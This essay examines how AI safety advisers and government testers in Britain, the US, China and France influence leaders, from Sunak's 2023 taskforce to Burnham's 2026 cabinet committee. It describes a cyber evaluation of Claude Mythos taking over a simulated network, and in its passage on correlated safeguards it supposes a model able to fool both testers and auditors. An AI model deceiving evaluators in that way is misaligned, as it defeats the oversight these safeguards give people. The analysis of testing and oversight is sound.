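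A high acceptance rate can overstate officials' influence, because they choose what to recommend and know what the minister is likely to accept. The civil servant acknowledges that officials always try to fit a recommendation to the government's agenda and the minister's ambitions. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, drops 60 that the minister would refuse, and submits the other 40. If the minister accepts 38, the acceptance rate is 95%, but the team got only 38% of what it wanted.

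Even 38% may overstate the team's influence, because the minister might have done some of those things without being asked. Let *a* be the share of submissions the minister accepts, and *w* the share where the minister accepts something that would have happened anyway. The share on which advice changed the outcome is

*I = a − w*.

If the acceptance rate *a* is 0.95 in two departments, but *w* is 0.90 in one and 0.10 in the other, advice made a difference in 5% of cases in the first and 85% in the second. So we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether a civil service is powerful or obedient.

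There is some evidence for each side. Ministers interviewed by the Institute for Government (2026) valued officials' expertise and thought they meant well in trying to adapt to individual preferences, which suggests a high *w*. A former civil servant from Singapore replied to the essay with a joke from the service there, that they had signed up for evidence-based policy-making and ended up doing policy-based evidence-making. On the other side, *Could the Civil Service Restrain a Populist, Anti-Democratic Government?* argues that ministers' instructions are rarely specific, so officials use discretion at almost every stage before and after the decision.

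The essay's other estimates suggest that civil servants have a more modest influence. The essay estimates that they make 90% of detailed decisions, but that 90% of those decisions keep things as they are. Together, these figures imply that civil servants make a change in about 9% of detailed decisions. That could still be a lot of influence in a new field, where there is less of a status quo to maintain.

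The value of *w* probably varies more by subject than by country. Most ministers take office with a view on taxes, but very few who took office in 2023 had a view on whether a government should test chatbots before release. An adviser should have the most influence over a leader who wants to act but doesn't know what to do. So in any account of an influential adviser, the main thing to look for is what the leader wanted beforehand.

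### Downing Street in 2023

The British government had already set up an AI taskforce, with an initial £100 million, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street in May 2023. Advancing approaches to AI safety was only part of its purpose. According to the official account of the visit (UK Government, 2023), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the companies discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. Sunak also wanted to build up Britain's AI capability and improve public services, and the companies agreed to work on these aims with the taskforce.

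TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that, after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, invited them to a summit that autumn, and got each of them to agree to give the government access to new models before release.

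TIME attributed this to two people with knowledge of the meeting, but the dates don't quite match. The government published its account of the meeting on 24 May, and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, didn't publish the declaration until 30 May. Sunak may have seen the declaration early, since people signed it before publication, or the sources may have merged two conversations. The promise of access is better supported, because Sunak announced it in a speech that June.

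Before anyone drafted a plan, Sunak seems to have been worried about the risks of AI, or at least curious enough to raise them with people he was trying to attract to Britain. He also wanted a role for the country, and Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023) quotes his ambition to make it "not just the intellectual home, but the geographical home" of AI safety regulation. A summit served both aims. When critics complained that the guest list was narrow and the agenda too gloomy, he gave another major speech on the subject a week before the summit opened, as the Institute for Government (2023) recorded.

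According to TIME, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies, helped design the taskforce that spring. In August the government put him and Jonathan Black, a former senior diplomat, in charge of preparing the summit. Clifford could call the companies and be sure of an answer, which few civil servants could have done then. Sunak could easily have held some kind of AI summit without him, but it seems less likely that the taskforce would have turned so quickly from a broad programme on AI capability and safety into a team that tests models.

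The small group in Downing Street also made mistakes. The phrase Sunak announced, "early or priority access", left almost all the details undecided, and the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies saw this as a request to hand over their most valuable property. The government dropped the request once it became clear that testers could work through a chat interface, and officials privately conceded that they should never have made it. Officials did get the companies to promise not to keep logs of the tests. A technical expert in the first meeting might have saved everyone several weeks, which is a reasonable argument for having more such experts advise prime ministers.

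### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 had many more authors. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to require developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It also directed NIST to write testing standards and gave agencies dozens of other tasks. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported deadlines of 90 to 365 days, with the safety items due first.

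Biden's staff say he needed little persuading. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, recalled Biden telling them to move as fast as the technology or faster. Biden's science council and cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. In the final week, a 30-minute meeting to review the text ran to 70 minutes, during a war in the Middle East and a fight over the House speakership. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and had learned that three seconds of someone's voice were enough to clone it. Reed also said that a *Mission: Impossible* film they watched together, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, gave Biden plenty more to worry about.

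Staff arranged much of this education. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, showed Biden ChatGPT about six months before the order. They asked it to explain an obscure legal case to a first grader, then to turn the case into a song. TIME's profile *Arati Prabhakar* suggests that the order might not have happened without her. Staff who arrange a demonstration like this control what reaches the leader. They can make AI more concrete than a written briefing would, without telling the president what to do.

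Ben Buchanan came to the White House from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown research group, and became Biden's special adviser on AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, recruited Buchanan under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it, which drew criticism because of CSET's donors. Buchanan helped design the chip controls and worked on the order. He told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", which is a fair defence but also shows that an adviser can do little alone.

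Several other people also get credit for the order. Reed called Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, a "driving force" behind it, according to The Washington Times (2024). Landers and Barr (2023) reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* that the former president had helped. Most of these accounts come from colleagues being generous at the moment of success.

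More useful evidence comes from comparing what Biden is known to have worried about with what the order contained. Boak and O'Brien connect fake images to his decision to prioritise labelling AI-generated content. He also wanted to protect older people from telephone scams. There is no public account of him asking for a duty to report tests of very large models, let alone a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The duty was not entirely new, since it built on voluntary promises that the companies had made that summer. But it is the part of the order that people worried about catastrophic risk would have cared about most, and it looks much more like the work of staff than of the president. If so, Biden's alarm led to the order, but his advisers determined how much of it dealt with frontier models.

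### The AI Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and soon afterwards asked for a plan to achieve American "dominance" in AI. Ball worked in the science office for under four months, from mid-April to 11 August 2025, according to MeriTalk. He wrote a first draft of the plan in about two weeks. By his account, the late-April version was about 75% similar to the final one.

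Ball spent the rest of the time getting agencies to agree. Each agency received only the paragraphs and recommended actions that concerned it, which reduced the risk of leaks and stopped officials from objecting to things outside their business. The Commerce Department saw nearly the whole plan because it appeared in almost every part. Dividing the plan this way turned one very large negotiation into 20 or perhaps 40 smaller ones running in parallel. Ball also used AI models to simulate agencies' objections before hearing the real ones. The agencies saw the full text only at the very end, and even then had to approve only their own parts.

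The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) still contained a surprising amount about safety, given that it accused Biden of preparing "an onerous regulatory regime". It had sections on building an "evaluations ecosystem", on research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control, and on testing frontier models for national security risks. It told the testing center, by then called CAISI, to run those tests with the companies. Cybersecurity Dive noted a recommendation that agencies recruit leading AI researchers to help with the testing. CSET highlighted a new research programme on interpretability and control at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed the focus on standards and said the recommendations on interpretability all seemed useful for frontier AI security.

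Biden's reporting duty did not come back. The testing center got the new task of checking whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. Under the plan, NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

It is unclear how much of this was due to Ball. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein that nothing he deeply cared about and pushed for was left out. That could mean the drafter was very powerful, but it could equally mean the White House had hired a drafter who already agreed with it. Ball's account of the hiring process is good reason to take the second possibility seriously. He said that officials who vet White House staff asked candidates to predict the president's position on questions the president had never considered, such as legal liability for AI, and to argue for the prediction. Anyone who passes that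 test will tend to push for things the president will accept. Ball also warned against thinking that an expert who knows more than the president may quietly depart from the president's wishes.

The Commerce Department had announced in June that the testing center would survive under a new name, so the administration had chosen to keep government testing before the plan came out. But the goal of "dominance" doesn't obviously require interpretability research. The previous November, before Ball joined the government, he had set out how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously. Most likely, Trump wanted to win the AI race, the agencies wanted to keep their programmes, and a drafter who cared about safety found wording that satisfied both. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, all more senior than Ball, signed the plan.

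The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that agencies had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly implemented 54 and were working on nine. The think tank could not verify the other 33 from public information. This is roughly what one would expect, since the plan is written as a list of things agencies "should" do. Agencies did best where one department could meet a recommendation by issuing a document, and worst where they needed funding, construction or cooperation between agencies. Testing is among the better results, since CAISI published evaluations of several Chinese models and assessed one of them jointly with the British institute. However, the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use those evaluations.

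### Experts and the Politburo

Experts have a more formal route to the top leadership in China than in the United States. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* explains that the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, holds regular study sessions at which an outside academic or government expert leads a discussion. On 25 April 2025 the subject was AI, for the first time since 2018, and Sinocism identified the speaker as Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the analyst Paul Triolo called such sessions important opportunities for experts to inform senior leaders.

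Xi Jinping then gave a speech, and CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the official report of it. Xi mostly talked about achieving superiority, making better domestic chips and software, and using AI in science, but he also called for new laws and for systems to monitor AI's risks. ChinaTalk noticed that this language resembled documents from the China AI Safety and Development Association, which had proposed warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks. It concluded that the thinking of safety-minded experts such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan was finding "resonance at the very top". Xue had lectured at three earlier study sessions.

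Resemblance is weak evidence of influence, though, because experts who want to reach Xi use his vocabulary. At the 2018 session he had already said that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. The party also chooses the topic and the speaker, so an invitation may show that the leadership had already decided to take AI seriously and wanted an authority to confirm it.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traces how ideas move from scholars, companies and journalists through the ministries and into binding rules, within limits set by the party's ideology. His *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to technological progress and competition with other countries. Ball made much the same bargain with "dominance". Experts get a hearing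 when they present safety as part of becoming strong, but probably not as a reason to slow down.

Chinese experts also help write technical standards. The national committee on cybersecurity standards, which brings together academics, companies and officials, published a framework in September 2024 that listed loss of human control among the risks of AI. Some experts have also formed their own association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the creation of this association, whose language ChinaTalk recognised in Xi's speech. Its founders had to win the state's attention after they had built it, whereas Britain's institute began with a prime minister's decision.

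### When another adviser gets the last word

The objection to this is that advisers can easily lose their access, because they leave when the leader does. Pirate Wires described the people who wrote Biden's AI policy as biding their time in the hope of writing national policy again. Even while the leader is in office, someone else may make the final decision.

In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order, prepared by White House staff, that set up voluntary tests of frontier models. David Sacks had left his post as the president's AI adviser but still attended official briefings on the order, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had indicated he wouldn't oppose the tests. He then told Trump that the voluntary scheme could become a licensing system in practice. Lawfare quoted an official as saying that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's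 AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump postponed the order on Thursday.

A few telephone calls from people who didn't hold the relevant government jobs outweighed weeks of staff work. This complicates the case for recommending an advisory post, because it suggests that the president's trust matters more than the post does. A junior official in the science office can draft an entire order and still have less influence over whether it is issued than a friend who can call the president.

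But Trump signed a revised version of the staff's text 12 days after the postponement. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that he approved it after a high-level meeting on the evening of 1 June and that aides finished the wording the next morning, the day he signed. Little had changed except that the period of early access was shorter. The callers had stopped the first signing but hadn't written an alternative, so when officials grew more worried about models that could hack into critical infrastructure, the staff's draft was the one available.

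A short period of access can also be enough if the adviser uses it to create something that other people will run. Clifford's summit role was always temporary, and shortly after the summit he told a parliamentary committee that he would leave that Friday, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The taskforce he had helped design became a permanent institute that same month, and Sunak lost power the following July. The institute was still operating in 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous for general release. CEPA, a think tank, reports that the institute was the only non-American body with access and that it published its evaluation within a week. But Anthropic chose to grant that access, so the British government still depended on AI companies' goodwill, as it had when it gave up asking for the weights.

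## The case for doing both jobs at once

People who favour combining the two routes want those who test models to advise leaders as well. A tester could probably have told Sunak's officials in 2023 that they didn't need the models' weights. Supporters also argue that tests give leaders facts they could otherwise get only from the companies, and that leaders who value those facts protect the testers' funding, staff and freedom.

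Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, used a historical example in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in mills, but the laws achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, at first just four people for thousands of mills. While enforcing the law, the inspectors also reported regularly to the Home Secretary, and their evidence helped to shape the Factory Act of 1844, which made owners fence dangerous machinery.

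### What Irving saw from inside

Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK institute and started work in April 2024. In his first days there, he helped word the commitments that 16 companies made a month later at the AI summit in Seoul. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

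The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" lets a company release a model capable of explaining how to make a biological weapon, as long as its safeguards stop users from getting the instructions. Without the phrase, that capability alone might block the release. People who test safeguards by trying to break them are well placed to judge whether they are adequate. Irving doesn't identify the words he worked on, so this example only illustrates why a politician might want a tester to read the draft.

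In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that staff at the institute who use their freedom to do things differently and get results tend to receive more freedom. He also reports that the results on Claude Mythos got wide attention in the British government and others. If he is right, good testing gives staff access to leaders, which makes better testing possible. Failure presumably has the opposite effect, since a team that missed something important would find it harder to ask for another exception to the hiring rules.

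Irving wrote this as an insider who was leaving for family reasons, planned to keep advising the institute, and invited readers to apply for his job. He can report that officials used technical work, but it is harder for anyone to know what they would have done without it.

Irving had expected to give up safety research to advise on policy, but came to think this was "a bad take", because independent research had far more scope than he had realised. He writes that some of the institute's work is good because it happens inside government, but concedes that some is good simply because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A nonprofit could do that second kind of work, and Irving left to start one.

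### From a practice network to a ministers' letter

The tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are the best public example of test results reaching ministers. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute published its findings on 13 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the testers estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model averaged 16. Mythos also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

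A team that stopped after one attempt would probably have missed the full takeover. The testers also let the model use a large amount of text, and it was still improving when it reached the limit. Ministers are unlikely to have chosen the number of attempts or the text limit.

Two days after the evaluation came out, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to British business leaders. In their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they cited the institute's tests and asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under an existing government scheme and sign up for free warnings of attacks. The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the finding on to operators of essential services.

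The documented response was modest. The ministers acknowledged that they would recommend the same steps against ordinary attacks, a cyber security bill was already going through Parliament, and Anthropic's announcement might have prompted some kind of warning anyway. The institute added confirmation from a source that wasn't selling the model, and an estimate of the trend. It had assessed that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. The ministers didn't explain exactly what was doubling, but the faster rate means an eightfold increase over a year, compared with a little less than threefold at the earlier rate.

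The finding also changed as it was passed on. The institute called Mythos "a step up" from earlier models. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that it was "substantially more capable" at attacking than any model the institute had assessed, whereas Ofcom wrote "incrementally more capable". The ministers also didn't mention that the testers couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company, because the practice networks had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported those limits alongside the letter, as well as a warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier and others against overstating the immediate threat.

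The ministers' letter left out the caveat even though the institute's chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI at the time. She may never have seen the draft, or she may have thought the detail didn't belong in a letter to business leaders. The example is therefore weaker support for having a tester help ministers write their letters than it first appears.

A better argument is that test results go out of date quickly. In April, Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves systems like those that run industrial equipment. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that by mid-May a newer version had completed it in three of ten attempts and the first simulation in six of ten. A minister who had read only the April results would have been wrong about Mythos's capabilities within five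 weeks.

### Jade Leung's two posts

Jade Leung is the clearest case of one person doing both jobs. She was governance lead at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer in 2023. In August 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser, replacing Matt Clifford (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She reported directly to Starmer and to the technology secretary, then Peter Kyle, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute.

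The arrangement lasted about thirteen and a half months. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and kept her on, but at the end of September she gave up both full-time posts, running the institute's technical work and advising the Prime Minister, for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford, so in December 2026 she still has a role in both places. Burnham was still looking for a successor on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report.

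While Leung held both posts, the institute survived a reorganisation that could have harmed it. Burnham abolished its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Government Digital Service, which modernises online public services, went to the culture department instead. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, James Ball (2026) called that department a political "minnow" and recalled that the digital service had succeeded early on because the Cabinet Office could strong-arm reluctant departments for it.

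That is how access is supposed to protect a technical team, and Leung's presence may have helped, but there is no public evidence that it was decisive. A new Prime Minister had other reasons to keep the institute close, since it had just tested a model that frightened governments and it works with the security services.

It is also unclear how much of her time in Downing Street she spent on safety. When she stepped down, Narayan credited her with building up the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants to speed up data center construction. Burnham's tribute, in the same Cabinet Office announcement, was more general. Neither mentioned a safety decision she had changed as adviser.

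The institute could still reach the Prime Minister two months after she left. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham the letter that he read to MPs on 30 November. They warned that "there is no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. At the same hearing, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

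The letter was not the only influence. Hackers had attacked the benefits system the week before, and Burnham told MPs that AI tools had helped them (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). He had also spoken that weekend to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Still, the institute got its warning read out in Parliament without having a chief technology officer who also advised the Prime Minister. Its director, De Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI and so knew how Downing Street worked. Doing the two jobs one after the other may give a person much of the benefit of doing them together.

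### One person or two

A simple model helps to separate the case for combining the routes from the case for combining them in one person. Suppose someone spends a share *t* of their time on testing and the rest on advising. Let *a* be the value of a full-time tester, *b* the value of a full-time adviser, *c* the extra value from having the same person do both, and *d* the cost of switching between them. The total is

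*V = at + b(1 − t) + ct(1 − t) − d*,

where *d* is zero for anyone who does only one job. An even split gives (*a* + *b*)/2 + *c*/4 − *d*. With invented values of *a* = 10, *b* = 8, *c* = 12 and *d* = 1, that comes to 11, slightly better than the 10 from full-time testing. If *c* is only 8, the split gives 10 and there is no point in it.

The comparison changes when the government can hire two people. Two people who each split their time together produce 22. A full-time tester and a full-time adviser produce 18, plus whatever they gain by talking to each other. If that gain is more than 4, the specialists produce more. A shared office and a weekly meeting might well be enough to achieve this.

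An adviser with only Dean Ball's five minutes for a question probably can't phone a tester, wait for an answer and understand it. Someone who has run the test can also handle follow-up questions that the briefing didn't cover. Doing both jobs therefore makes most sense in a crisis, or in a government with too few technical people to fill both posts well. Staff shortages are a weaker reason in Britain now that the institute has grown so much.

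Splitting time between the two jobs also harms some people's work more than others'. A manager with good deputies can spend half the week elsewhere without stopping any tests, but a researcher who does the same may soon be out of date. At first, about 80% of Irving's technical advice was on one narrow subject, how to build a structured argument that an AI system is safe. By the end, about 80% was spread across most of the institute's research teams. He enjoyed this, and it may have been the best use of his time, but somebody else had to do the detailed work.

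### Whose tester is it?

Testers who work closely with a leader may feel pressure to find what the leader wants. In Britain that pressure has changed direction. Starmer wanted growth from AI, and the official notice of Leung's appointment tied her work to that goal, so reassuring results would have suited him. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, so alarming results suit him. The institute dated its letter the day before his hearing, and he asked for it to be published. A sceptic could easily suspect that Downing Street wanted a warning to read out.

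Defenders would answer that the institute publishes its methods along with its conclusions. In the Mythos evaluation it reported the number of attempts, the average steps completed and the reasons its practice networks were easier than real ones. A result like "three out of ten" is hard to distort to please a Prime Minister, because the company that owns the model can check it. The November letter's judgements about the future are easier to distort, because nobody can check them by rerunning a test, though its authors described themselves as "highly uncertain". Leaders mostly want to know what will happen next, so a tester who gets closer to them will have to offer more of these judgements. Irving's remark about work behind the scenes suggests that the public sees only some of them.

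Closeness to the Prime Minister can also make a tester less accountable to everybody else. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained to de Zoete that it had asked to meet the institute in July and had waited until that week for confirmation. The reorganisation is perhaps the likelier explanation for the delay, as a consultant had told James Ball in July not to expect any work from the government before September or October. But the delay might also have been an early sign that the institute answers only to the Prime Minister.

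Careers raise a similar problem. Leung came from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. Clifford, her predecessor as adviser, later took a global lobbying role, and correspondence on UK Parliament's website records an MP's concern about it. Neither fact shows that anyone distorted a test. But when one person holds both posts, people who doubt the adviser's loyalties will also doubt the tests. Separating the jobs would limit the damage. The usual reply is that almost everyone who understood these models in 2023 had worked for an AI company, so a government that refused to hire them would have had to take the companies' word for everything. Sunak told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

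The institute also needs the companies' trust, because they give it access to their models voluntarily. In September 2026, while Leung still held both posts, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos five months earlier. This strongly suggests that influence over a Prime Minister doesn't guarantee access to a model. It is poor evidence that the institute had lost its standing as a neutral tester, because Anthropic may have had reasons unrelated to the institute's place in government.

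Defenders of the combined role can use this to support their case. Only ministers can put a bill before Parliament with a good chance of making access compulsory, and testers know best what the law would need to cover. But an institute that recommended such a law would be asking for more power for itself, so Burnham would need advice from someone who didn't work there.

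## The case against relying on government staff

Critics of relying on AI safety staff in government worry that an institute asking ministers for more power may look self-interested and may also be ignored. Some think the staff are too weak to change much unless leaders already want to act. Others think unelected people with strong views about AI shouldn't steer policy, especially when outside donors pay their salaries. These last two criticisms can't both be true of the same job, but each is true of some government jobs.

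### Quiet work and its limits

*The invisible side of AI governance* (Charbel-Raphael, 2026) is one of the fullest recent defences of inside influence. It argues that open letters and press statements get the attention while much of the work that matters happens in private. Charbel-Raphael works just outside government as co-founder of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, and says that about 70% of its work consists of memos and letters to a single policymaker. He asks readers whether they know who convinced Rishi Sunak about AI risk, who negotiated the Seoul commitments, or who set up the whistleblower channel at the EU AI Office, and admits that he often doesn't know either. Somebody did each of these things, but the list can't show how much the outcome depended on that person.

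His preference for the executive is based largely on French politics. British prime ministers come from Parliament, and backbenchers can force a government to act, so briefing hundreds of MPs makes some sense there. In France, the EU's AI Act has already settled much of the legislation. The president's office, the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide most of what is left, including what the French AI safety institute does. He would rather talk to the two or three people who matter in those offices than try to persuade a parliament.

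Charbel-Raphael started out in what he calls "bazooka mode", arriving at meetings with urgent talking points and delivering them whatever the official needed that day. This can work on MPs, because there are always more of them. It is riskier when only three or four people matter and they all know each other, since one bad meeting can do a lot of harm. So he learned to be a "useful assistant". He found out what an official was working on that month and sent a short note about it, even if the subject wasn't his main concern. Weeks or months later, the official might call with a question closer to that concern. By then he had become a trusted adviser and could speak frankly.

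He offers two results that outsiders can check. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process sends AI companies a questionnaire and publishes the answers. CeSIA helped add questions about protecting whistleblowers and about the thresholds at which severe risks would become unreasonable "unless adequately mitigated". A draft UNESCO report on red lines for AI covered how people use the technology but not how AI systems behave. CeSIA wrote a section on behaviour, and UNESCO's drafters included it.

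CeSIA is a nonprofit, so its record is only indirect evidence about government employees, though Charbel-Raphael urges more people to take government jobs. He concedes that an election can end access to the executive, that each briefing takes time and reaches one person, and that much of CeSIA's strategy has to wait if the United States refuses to engage until 2028. A colleague told him that public pressure may have given insiders their access, and he partly agreed.

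Insiders and outsiders may also disagree about whether safeguards fail independently. Insiders tend to favour many partial safeguards, such as evaluations, audits, incident reports and liability rules. Suppose there are five, and each misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵), and an official who adds a sixth has done something useful. But a model that can fool testers might fool auditors in the same way. If there is a 10% chance that a single ability defeats every safeguard at once, the overall failure rate is at least 10%, and a sixth safeguard with the same weakness barely helps. Charbel-Raphael accepts that correlated failures would defeat the case for many partial safeguards. He expects audits, thresholds and liability rules to fail for different reasons, but is less sure about purely technical safeguards.

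### Wording that was already acceptable

One of Charbel-Raphael's main measures of success is how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. According to Charbel-Raphael, Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding limits on superintelligence, objects that a high count is a sign of "having been optimized by the world, not of having optimized it". Officials adopt wording that is already politically acceptable. An adviser who notices which wording they adopt will write more like it, and the count will rise without any change in policy. The British civil servant's estimate that ministers accept 95% of recommendations has the same weakness.

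CeSIA's example of the Hiroshima question about thresholds looks a lot like the pattern Alfour describes, because the Seoul commitments already contained the words "unless adequately mitigated". Its example of the UNESCO section is better evidence of influence, because the draft had left the subject out. But a UNESCO report isn't binding, and adding a new idea to a document may be easier when little depends on it.

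In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Alfour (2026) favours talking to politicians directly about extinction and binding regulation. He recalled experts warning ControlAI that politicians could not bear to hear about either. ControlAI told them anyway, and in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom supported its campaign. The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026. Alfour regards a job at a government testing institute as one of several respectable ways to avoid talking to politicians about these issues. He also criticised the UK institute for publishing a report on AI trends that didn't mention extinction.

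Readers questioned how much the 112 signatures were worth. One counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, about 5% of the House. The other signatories sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. The same reader looked up five of the 35 and found that one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Alfour replied that he had set out to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to. The signatures support that narrower claim. They are weak evidence that his method produces laws, because it is very easy for a politician to sign, much as it is for an official to adopt a familiar phrase.

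The criticism of the UK institute is also dated, given the warning it sent Burnham in November 2026. An official body can evidently give such a warning when the Prime Minister wants to hear it, but it is harder to know what the institute would have written to a Prime Minister who didn't.

A commenter who works closely with French AI policy groups raised a different problem: nobody corrects work done in private. A bad public report attracts criticism and damages its author's reputation, but the author of a bad private memo may face neither and so go on writing bad memos. If only three or four officials matter, one clumsy group can also end every other group's access without any of them learning why. And someone who has spent months becoming a trusted adviser has a strong reason not to bring up anything unwelcome. The commenter wanted inside work to continue, but with advisers explaining openly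 what they believe and why. Charbel-Raphael agrees at least that an adviser who never gets round to explaining the risks becomes a sycophant.

Civil servants probably feel this pressure more than visitors do, since they can't easily walk away from a minister who dislikes bad news. But they have some protection that a nonprofit lacks. Colleagues in several teams comment on a submission before it reaches the minister, and parliamentary committees can demand explanations. Outsiders can also check the UK institute's published evaluations, but they can't check what is said privately in Downing Street.

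### What outside pressure can't do

CeSIA's co-founder came somewhat closer to the critics' view in a companion essay on political will, also from the summer of 2026. He argued that AI safety is held back less by a lack of research than by a lack of powerful people who understand the danger, and estimated that between 100 and 1,000 of them need to understand it. By his rough estimate, at least a third of the policymakers he had met at international forums had never discussed it. Of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI, about 7% raised something like loss of control and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or something comparable.

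He blamed his own side for part of this. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines, named no specific risks in a joint submission because they hoped this would get them a hearing. CeSIA declined to sign it, but had removed the page about risks from its own website, which he now considers a mistake. He argued that a recommendation adopted without the reasons behind it doesn't last, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. If he is right, a safety clause that a skilful drafter gets past an indifferent minister is unlikely to last.

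The essay argues for the kind of work its author's organisation does, as he points out. Its best argument also partly supports relying on government staff. He thinks a single half-hour meeting changes almost nothing, and that people change their minds after hearing the same message many times from independent sources. A civil servant in the minister's department might get fifty meetings a year, compared with two for a visitor from a nonprofit, though the minister may well count all fifty as one source.

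Even after a very successful public campaign, officials still have to turn its demands into definitions, tests and penalties. Charbel-Raphael makes this point about the EU's AI Act, whose success he thinks depends on how the AI Office carries it out and whether commissioners are willing to impose fines. He also notes that the Act doesn't cover military uses or models a company keeps to itself, so only governments' own decisions can deal with those.

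American politics in May 2026 showed how public support and staff work depend on each other. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulating AI. That support didn't prevent the delay to Trump's order, and he eventually signed a text his staff had already drafted.

Jess Whittlestone, a policy adviser at a British think tank, suggests three approaches in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*: making better arguments to leaders and the public, finding policies that reduce AI risk while serving goals the government already has, and preparing plans for when interest returns. Government staff can do at least the last two. Better preparation for cyberattacks, for example, appeals to ministers who care about national security but have never thought about superintelligence. Her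 suggestions weaken the claim that inside work is pointless under an unwilling leader, but the most ambitious policies would still depend on someone else changing the leader's mind.

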